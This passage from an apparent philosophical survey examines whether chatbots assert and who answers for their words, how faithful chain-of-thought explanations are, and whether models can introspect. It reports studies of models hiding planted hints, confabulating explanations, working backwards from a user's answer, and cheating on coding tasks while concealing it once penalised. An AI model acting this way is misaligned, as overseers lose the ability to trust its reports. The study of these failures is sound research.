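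Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests a middle position based on two things that usually occur together in people but not in models. One is responsiveness to norms, which means adjusting and repairing what one says so that the conversation keeps working. The other is ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. A model that says Paris is the capital of France will also say that Paris is in France, deny that Lyon is the capital, and usually respond to corrections. Leighton concludes that models take part in the practice of language without being responsible agents within it.

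Scientific journals have a similar policy. *Nature* and two bodies that advise editors have ruled out ChatGPT as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper, even one it contributes to. Sambrotta thinks this position is unstable because, on his view, something that can't take responsibility hasn't made a claim, and so hasn't contributed one. Leighton's distinction seems to fit the facts better, because an editor can check a model's proof, find a gap and have the model repair it, regardless of who would take responsibility if the proof were wrong.

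Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no ability could give a model the responsibility it lacks. In an exchange between a person and a model, however capable the model is, the person decides what counts as correct, only people are accountable, and the output has whatever standing people give it. For Fenoglio, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. He acknowledges that no evidence about behaviour could show that a model meets this criterion. Similarly, knowing the law doesn't make someone a judge, because somebody has to appoint her.

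The comparison with a judge also leaves open the possibility of appointing machines. Fenoglio allows that future institutions might do so, but he doesn't say what conditions a machine would have to meet. One plausible condition is that it can keep track of its own undertakings. Suppose robot D tells Ward 4 that it will arrive by three, and the harness then restarts its session. The new session has no record of the promise, so nobody can sensibly ask the robot why it is late. The hospital could fix this with a ledger of everything the robot has undertaken, which the harness would copy into each new session. The scorekeepers could then hold the robot to its undertakings, though it would still have nothing to lose by breaking them.

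### Speaking for a company

Often the obvious candidate to answer for a machine's words is the organisation that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay.

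Philosophers describe some such cases as proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through another, as a minister may through a spokesman. Sambrotta objects that a proxy needs a definite principal, and ordinary conversations with chatbots don't have one. If someone asks a general-purpose assistant about a medieval king, its developer hasn't made any claim about him. The objection is weaker for robot D, because the hospital placed it in the corridor partly to tell people things like "the corridor is blocked".

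Even there, answering for the words can mean justifying them or compensating somebody who relied on them. The hospital can pay compensation if the statement was false, but its managers can't answer when the nurse asks how the robot knows that the corridor is blocked. The robot can tell her what its camera shows, but it can't compensate anyone. With a human porter, she could get both the justification and the apology from one person.

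### Function and sanction

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two conditions for a machine to assert something on its own account. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their purpose is to convey how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

A language model that has had only its first stage of training fails the first condition, because continuing a lie or a fairy tale fulfils its function as well as continuing a weather report does. Models trained further to be correct, or to keep to what their sources support, may meet this condition, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they still fail the second. On this account, today's models assert nothing, and only people who use a model to speak for them could answer for its words as assertions.

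Whether a machine can be sanctioned for what it says depends on what counts as a sanction. Brandom describes a community that lets people enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The community might beat offenders, or it might bar them from the next festival. Barring someone from a festival changes what she is permitted to do, whether or not she likes festivals. Similarly, nurses who have twice caught a robot in an error about the lifts may stop taking its word about lifts, and the robot then loses some of its standing as a speaker. Current machines can be sanctioned in this way, if a loss of standing is enough. But if a sanction has to threaten something the speaker wants, the machine needs aims of its own, and it is an open question whether any machine has them.

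Sambrotta also discusses "proto-assertion", a middle category that treats chatbots like children just learning to talk. He rejects it because he thinks models have no sensitivity to norms of inference at all. That view is hard to defend for Claude, which identified a conflict between its claim about comfort and the supposed studies. The comparison with children suggests that parents, or here developers, are responsible for most of what the beginner says and hand over that responsibility gradually. But a child takes on responsibility as she comes to care about what others think of her word, and better inferences alone wouldn't bring that about.

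### Make-believe

Perhaps nobody asserts anything when a chatbot produces text, and we only pretend that someone does. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. On this view, we use them as props in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks to us. An object can serve as a prop even if nobody intended it for that use, as when an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana.

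Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet soon after she began typing to it, she asked him to leave the room. He feared that his program had induced "delusional thinking" in a normal person. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining that the program was an intelligent listener. She could imagine this while believing that it wasn't one, but she couldn't sensibly believe both that it was and that it wasn't.

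Make-believe can also teach us real facts. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we pretend that Italy is a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in a similar way, much as we learn from maps and scientific instruments.

This account explains how people can confide in a machine they know is a machine, but it fits the hospital example less well. A nurse who hears from the robot that the corridor is blocked and takes a patient the long way round doesn't seem to be pretending. The character is responsible for its words within the game, but outside it the robot is a kind of instrument, and we take complaints about a faulty instrument to whoever made it or chose to rely on it. Sambrotta accepts much of Mallory's account and proposes to call the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no agent who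 takes on the commitments. This term classifies the robot's words but doesn't identify who is responsible when they are wrong.

### Giving one's word

People already treat some machine announcements as they treat human ones. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport loudspeaker announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes a challenge by Freiman and Miller, who ask why the announcement would be an assertion when the employee makes it but not when the computer does.

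Almotahari replies that the two announcements pass on knowledge in different ways. In the central cases of human assertion, a speaker gives her word as part of a cooperative exchange. This cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to take proper account of what the other person is trying to find out and to act accordingly. He argues that language models are incapable of such respect, so they can't cooperate in this way and can't assert. On his view, a person who lies or testifies reluctantly in court still asserts, because assertion requires only the ability to cooperate.

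Almotahari argues that language models can't have discursive respect for us, though an assistant that works out what a user needs and answers accordingly seems to have something very like it. On this argument, respect within a shared project demands respect in return. If you do your part for my sake and I don't do mine for yours, I am "mooching" off you. Almotahari concludes that because we owe models no such respect, they can't have it for us.

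The argument is ingenious, but it starts from the claim that most needs support. People feel that they owe a chatbot nothing largely because they assume it has no attitudes towards them. Someone who came to think that a model cared about getting things right for her might conclude that she owed it something. Almotahari needs a reason to rule this out that doesn't assume the model lacks respect.

On his account, nobody gives their word when a chatbot speaks. Its reliable outputs may be more like the readings of a good clock, from which we can learn the time even though the clock hasn't told us anything. Anyone who relies on the reading takes the risk that it is wrong, and whoever maintains the clock is responsible for its accuracy.

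In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen also denies that models assert, but for a different reason. He argues that speech acts require an understanding of other minds, that this is a kind of causal understanding, and that language models can't learn about causes. The last premise is weaker for a machine like robot D, which can issue a command and observe what happens next.

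### Indifference to truth

A harsher description of chatbots draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit". Frankfurt says that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this idea to language models. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which a speaker tries to mislead people about his aims, from "soft" bullshit, produced without concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, since its designers built it to produce convincing text.

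The charge that chatbots bullshit, taken strictly, is hard to reconcile with the view that machines assert nothing. Frankfurt's bullshitter presents himself as telling people how things are, and we blame him because he could have taken the trouble to find out. A roulette wheel is also indifferent to truth, but nobody accuses it of bullshit. The charge fits a chatbot only if the chatbot is enough of a speaker to have duties it neglects, or if we are really accusing the people behind it.

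The charge fits some machines much better than others as a description of how their sentences depend on facts. It fits robot B exactly, because B would say a person was in the way no matter what was in the corridor. It doesn't fit robot C, whose sentence changes with the trigger, although C cares no more about truth than B does. Whether it fits robot D depends on D's training. If raters reward answers that sound right, D may learn to sound right. If developers check its answers against the facts, they give it a tendency to produce true sentences, which is part of what we want from a person who cares about the truth.

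Developers choose which of these to reward, and hospitals choose which machines to let speak. Suppose robot B tells a porter that the corridor is blocked, and he needlessly takes a patient in pain the long way round. B can't defend its claim because it had no evidence, and the hospital can't defend it either. But the porter can reasonably demand that the hospital explain why it let a machine with no information about the corridor make claims about it.

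## Whether the reasons a machine states are the ones it acted on

A nurse who challenges robot D can find out whether it can defend the reason it gives for stopping, but not whether that reason made it stop. People also defend reasons they never acted on, usually without lying. Psychologists were studying this decades before anyone ran similar experiments on language models.

### How people explain their own choices

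In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked the reason for the choice, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

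Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, and instead cite a plausible cause. Outsiders who had only heard about such experiments tended to guess the same causes the participants gave.

The stockings study is weaker evidence that people state false reasons than it first appears. Suppose a shopper worked from left to right and the last pair felt softest to her because of its position. Position would then be a cause of her choice, but the softness she felt could still be her motivating reason. She would have reported that reason correctly and left out the effect of position.

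This defence doesn't work for the experiment in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005). The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

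Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made with about as much confidence and detail as their real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". The man's explanation is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own behaviour.

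Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, recalls a more extreme case from Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. Experimenters showed the instruction "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient got up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no access to the instruction, but the patient still gave a fluent reason for walking.

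These studies don't show that people are usually wrong about why they act, because the experimenters picked situations in which the options hardly differed, or they secretly changed the outcome. A courier who says she braked because a man was in front of her is nearly always right. But a fluent, sincere and sensible explanation can be false, so fluency and good sense can't establish that a chatbot's explanation is true.

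### What faithfulness is

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what produced the output. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. Suppose robot D stops because its battery is low while a man is standing in the corridor. If it says it stopped because someone was in the way, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the man did not cause it to stop.

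An explanation can also be faithful when the act or answer was wrong. If a robot stops because it has mistaken a coat for a person, its explanation that it detected a person is faithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) makes a similar point about MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models in which roughly 6.7% of the official answers are wrong. Those errors distort a model's accuracy score but not its faithfulness score, because a model that follows a planted hint and then invents an unrelated justification is unfaithful whichever answer is right.

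A text can help an overseer, meaning a person or program that checks a machine's working for signs of trouble, without being faithful. If D's working mentions a plan to switch off its person detector, the hospital will want to know, even if that sentence had no effect on what D did next. An explanation might also accurately report some of what influenced the machine but omit the one thing the overseer needed. Researchers call this usefulness to an overseer monitorability, a separate property from faithfulness.

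### The hint test

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the output. Nisbett and Wilson knew that the table's right-hand side had an effect. With a language model, researchers can create such an influence by planting a hint:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
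3. They keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions and the hint changes 40 of the answers (the figures are invented). If the working acknowledges the hint in 8 of these cases, the faithfulness rate is

8 / 40 = 20%

The other 60 cases don't count, because the hint had no visible influence for the model to report. Some of the 40 answers might have changed without the hint, since models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If 6 of the 100 answers would have changed anyway, with three other options available, about 2 would have switched to the hinted one by chance. That hardly affects the estimate of a strong hint's influence, but it could account for much of the apparent influence of a weak one.

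### Results from 2023 to 2025

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, they gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions, and such biases reduced their accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. In their written reasoning, the models justified the biased answer on its merits. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

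In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same, changed the model's written reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model probably didn't need it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks they depended on it less in larger and more capable models.

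By 2025, developers were training models to write long chains of thought before answering, and some people hoped this text would reflect the models' reasoning more faithfully. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two such models six kinds of hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models had room to mention the hints, since the chains of thought that omitted them were longer on average than those that acknowledged them.

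The hint test can catch an omission, but it doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

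This is probably the clearest example of an unfaithful explanation from a machine, because the researchers could compare the explanation with the calculation itself. The model described the schoolbook method, which gives the right answer, but it hadn't used that method. It had learned to add by predicting correct sums and to describe addition by reading what people write about it, and nothing had forced its description to match its method. The example covers only one model and one easy kind of sum, though, and many people who add in their heads might also describe the method they learned at school.

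In another case from the same research, the model's working was wrong before it gave an answer. The researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and added that a user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer, so the model had worked backwards from 4 and presented the result as a calculation.

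### Hints in newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint was a professor's opinion, another was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and a third was an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into the answer key.

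The five text hints changed 10,276 answers. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer, and it found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained hardly any of the difference. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time but the supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time.

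DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported for it. This doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The model version and the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged may also have differed.

People who use a chatbot often see only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) therefore searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words that refer to a hint the model was given, such as "professor" and "unauthorized". Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its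 819 final answers.

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of these influences. But the figures don't establish that the models were hiding them. The final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and most people wouldn't list their sources in it either. The search was also crude. For example, it counted the word "source" anywhere in the text as acknowledging a hint planted in the question's metadata. Young also included answers that matched the hint even if the hint hadn't changed them.

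### Whether the written steps do any work

A chain of thought might mention everything relevant and still have no effect on the answer, because the model had already settled on one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the models' internal activity while they were still writing. On easy MMLU questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the text, while the models went on writing as if they were undecided.

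On difficult science questions, by contrast, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. When they backtracked or wrote something like "aha", the probes usually showed a large shift in the same response, so these remarks probably reflected real changes inside the models. Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder questions, with similar accuracy.

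Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of models. After some provisional guesses, a model typically becomes confident of one answer, often within a single step, and later steps don't change that answer's probability. Cutting the text off at that point shortened it by up to 55% and hardly affected performance.

If robot D has already decided to stop by the end of its first sentence about the corridor, the next ten sentences can't have led to that decision, but they may still have served as a check. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total keeps her answer, but she would have changed it if the second total had been different. To find out whether a step matters in this way, researchers have to change it and see whether the decision changes.

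Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had already solved correctly and altered one step of its reasoning, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the planted error in 3.9% of cases on primary-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without planted errors was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so it followed errors most often where it was least accurate.

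Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others, so the type of error could have caused this pattern. They therefore tried each type on the other kind of task. False statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases in primary-school mathematics, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases in harder arithmetic. Difficulty mattered more than the type of error. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model, but it was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, in which fewer errors led to wrong answers.

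The result makes sense given how people use notes. Someone whose notes say that 2 + 2 is 5 will ignore them, but she will probably carry a wrong figure through a long tax calculation. Similarly, a model's written steps are most likely to affect its answer when it would struggle to find one without them. If robot D only has to stop for a person directly ahead, its written working may have no effect on what it does. If it has to plan deliveries of samples to six wards with one lift out of order, the plan is more likely to depend on what it writes.

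Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried a simpler test on four commercial and open models. He asked each model for an answer without any working and compared it with the answer it gave after writing out its working. On 100 school mathematics problems, the two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta generated five solutions to each problem instead of one. He tested each solution separately, so the number of solutions should hardly affect the average. The jump therefore looks more like a fault in the measurement than a change in how Claude reasons.

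### What silence about a hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts omission as unfaithfulness. Every explanation leaves something out. The courier who says she braked for a man doesn't mention that her brakes work or that her employer trained her to stop for people, but that doesn't make her answer false. A chain of thought that omits the hint might likewise be incomplete without being unfaithful.

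They first ran the hint test on three small models and got the usual result: at least 80% of the influenced answers counted as unfaithful. They then took the chains of thought that had failed the test and replaced each with three dots. In many of their experiments this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one case 60%. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had affected it even though it never mentioned the hint.

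To separate the possible routes from a hint to an answer, they combined questions and chains of thought from different runs. Let p(q, w) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has question q and working w in front of it. Write q and w for the versions without a hint, and q′ and w′ for the version with the hint and the working it led to. Then:

direct effect = p(q′, w) − p(q, w)

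indirect effect = p(q, w′) − p(q, w)

The direct effect is the change in p when the model sees the hint but keeps the working it wrote without one. The indirect effect is the change in p when the model sees no hint but has the working it wrote with one. As an invented example, suppose p(q, w) is 0.10, p(q′, w) is 0.35 and p(q, w′) is 0.40. The direct effect is then 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the hint works partly by changing what the model writes.

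With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models. The hint influenced the written argument, which influenced the answer, although none of the arguments mentioned the professor. The models resemble the shopper who preferred the last pair of stockings because it felt softest.

This is a good reply to the claim that such working is mere decoration, but a reader can still be misled. Someone who sees an argument for B will naturally assume that the model would have made it without the professor's opinion. If the model would otherwise have argued for C, the text omits the most important fact about why the model supports B. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know, and the hint test alone doesn't show how much it matters.

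Zaman and Srivastava are less convincing when they argue that models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated many answers to each question and measured how often at least one acknowledged the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, one model came close to 90%. But if each attempt has a one-in-five chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so with probability

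1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%

A user who receives one answer would still find no mention of the hint four times out of five. Zaman and Srivastava reply that with the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But extra attempts would also make little difference to a model that almost never mentions a certain kind of hint. Zaman and Srivastava also admit that their automated judge was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated the other tests on cases that contained no words from the hint.

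#### Who decides what counts as a mention

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three models to check the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The differences between kinds of hint were much larger:

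| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

With the professor hint, 883 cases passed the keyword search and panel but failed with Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Young intended Sonnet to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. A model could write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out for itself, then choose B, which would mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as its reason. Sonnet's stricter test is therefore better for finding out whether a model has stated the reason it acted on.

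The choice of method can change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored with the keywords and panel, but seventh when scored with Sonnet. Scores of 25% in one study and 75% in another may therefore describe very similar behaviour.

#### Steps that matter but don't tell the whole story

Jia and Mu specify that their test measures how far the written steps constrain the answer, not whether those steps describe the model's internal calculation. A model's answer could depend on a written step because that step contains the number 14, even if the surrounding words give a false account of where the 14 came from.

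It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let models continue many times from each point in a solution and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem's setup, and the probability of its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote in almost the same words that it might have misplaced point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read such solutions were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, especially when the final answer was correct.

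Du and colleagues also combined this method with a hint. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge people's conduct in 100 short anecdotes. At least one step clearly shifted the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with a hint about which verdict to give. The hint had usually settled the verdict before the model wrote anything, and even steps that mentioned the hint made no difference. So a response can pass the hint test by naming the hint, even though nothing in its written reasoning affected the answer.

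### How training can reward acceptable reasons over true ones

A model can learn to write steps it doesn't use, even if no one rewards it for deception. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in which the numbers wrap round at 97. The researchers put random errors into some of the middle steps. When there were few errors, the networks used the middle step, so changing it changed the answer. Above a certain error rate, the networks learned to calculate the answer directly from the original expression and ignore the step they had written.

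The middle step had become a worse predictor of the answer than the question was. People also write many explanations that don't match how they reached their conclusions, so training on human text may put similar pressure on large models. Networks this small can't show whether that happens.

Training an assistant on people's ratings can also reward it for stating false reasons. Suppose robot D waits outside a ward twice while a nurse moves a bed. The first time, it waits because of the nurse. The second time, it waits because an old message in its context says that robots usually wait there. Both times it writes, "I waited to give the nurse room." A rater who sees the nurse and the sentence will probably approve both times. The true explanation of the second wait would sound thoughtless and might get a lower rating. The training would then make the considerate explanation more likely whether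 or not it was true.

Šekrst calls the resulting chain of thought "a social object" because what people accept as an explanation has shaped it. She also cites a warning from Korbak and colleagues that this can happen even if nobody rates the chain of thought. The same parameters produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so training a model to polish its answers may also polish its chain of thought.

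Developers can reward only results instead of rating explanations, but that doesn't guarantee faithful explanations either. Chen and colleagues trained models in situations where following a planted hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of these situations they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

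Training could also reward explanations for being true. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match what they do. If a model says it would refuse one request but not another, developers can check this by making both requests. If robot D says it would have kept going if the corridor had been empty, engineers can run the same situation with an empty corridor and reward the explanation only if D keeps going.

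This seems much better than rewarding explanations that sound right, but it works only for claims that someone can test. It might also teach a narrower habit than intended. Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models to mention artificial hints, because a model might learn to report those hints without reporting other influences more often.

### What a good but inoperative reason is worth

A reason can be good even if it didn't motivate whoever gives it. If a corrupt Chancellor argues that a tax would reduce child obesity, Parliament could sensibly pass it for that reason, whatever her own motive was.

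Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to stop a patient's medicine, and her notes mention that a consultant favours stopping it. The model advises her to stop it because it interacts dangerously with another medicine the patient takes. The interaction is real, but without the consultant's opinion the model would have advised her to continue. The doctor can look up the interaction and stop the medicine for that reason, which then justifies her decision as well as it would if the model had based its advice on it.

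But the stated reason gives her little help in predicting what the model will advise for the next patient. If the consultant is wrong about that patient, the model may still agree with him and give an equally plausible reason. And if the advice turns out badly, engineers who believe the stated reason will correct the model's information about drug interactions and leave its tendency to agree with consultants unchanged.

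Even for the first patient, checking the stated reason may not be enough. A model that starts from the consultant's conclusion can write a case for stopping that is true in every detail but leaves out the risks of stopping, so the doctor has to look for those risks herself.

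## Whether a machine can know its own reasons

Suppose robot D says that it stopped because someone was in the way, and engineers confirm that the reading "person detected" did produce the stop. The robot may still have no special knowledge of its own workings. Its context contains that reading followed by the stop command, and a nurse who read the same two lines would give the same explanation. If something else in the context had caused the stop, the robot and the nurse would both give the same wrong explanation.

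Introspection is reporting one's own inner states in a way that depends on those states. People confabulate reasons, but a courier can usually say why she braked without watching a video of herself. It is unclear how she does this. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

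To show that a language model introspects, researchers have to rule out two other ways it could describe itself correctly. It may be repeating something it learned in training, as when it calls itself a language model, or it may be inferring its state from text that anyone could read.

### Guessing one's own temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately thin definition of introspection. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The process need not be direct or private. On some accounts, people also learn about their own minds by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others.

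Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of reading aloud. They conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers say and so isn't introspection.

The second case concerns temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding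 "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a comparison. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, he is right, and his fever caused him to say so. But he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

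They therefore require privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks. On their definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because researchers can copy out every number inside a model. With enough computing they could learn anything that the model might report, so the model's only possible advantage is that it needs less computation to learn the same thing.

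Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual sentences, "crazy" sentences, or sentences of no particular kind. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the model that wrote them, and none did better than chance.

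This seems to show that models' reports of their temperature fail even the thin definition, which also requires accuracy. But it reveals little about what else models might report, because the program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities. The setting is therefore never among the network's internal states, and the network can only infer it from the resulting text, as an onlooker would.

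The two definitions also classify robot C differently. Its program looks up the variable that triggered the brakes and names it, so its report is accurate and has the right causal link. If the thin definition covered simple programs, C would introspect. On the thicker definition, whether C introspects depends on who else can read the variable. A bystander can't, but a technician with a cable can read it just as easily as C can, so C has no privileged access compared with him.

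### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model with privileged access should predict itself better than other models can predict it. Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Each model still predicted itself better than the others predicted it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes and criticises the experiment. According to Comșa and Shanahan, the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

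One explanation is that the model works through the hypothetical question as if someone had really asked it, then reports the result. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it would involve the model representing its own states. A person asked how she would vote in an imaginary election can do the same thing by considering the candidates and seeing whom she prefers. She then knows something about herself that others would have to guess, but she may still be wrong about why she prefers that candidate.

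Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that two models trained on different text will differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better simply because the other is unlike it. A fairer comparison uses two very similar models, such as two with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters.

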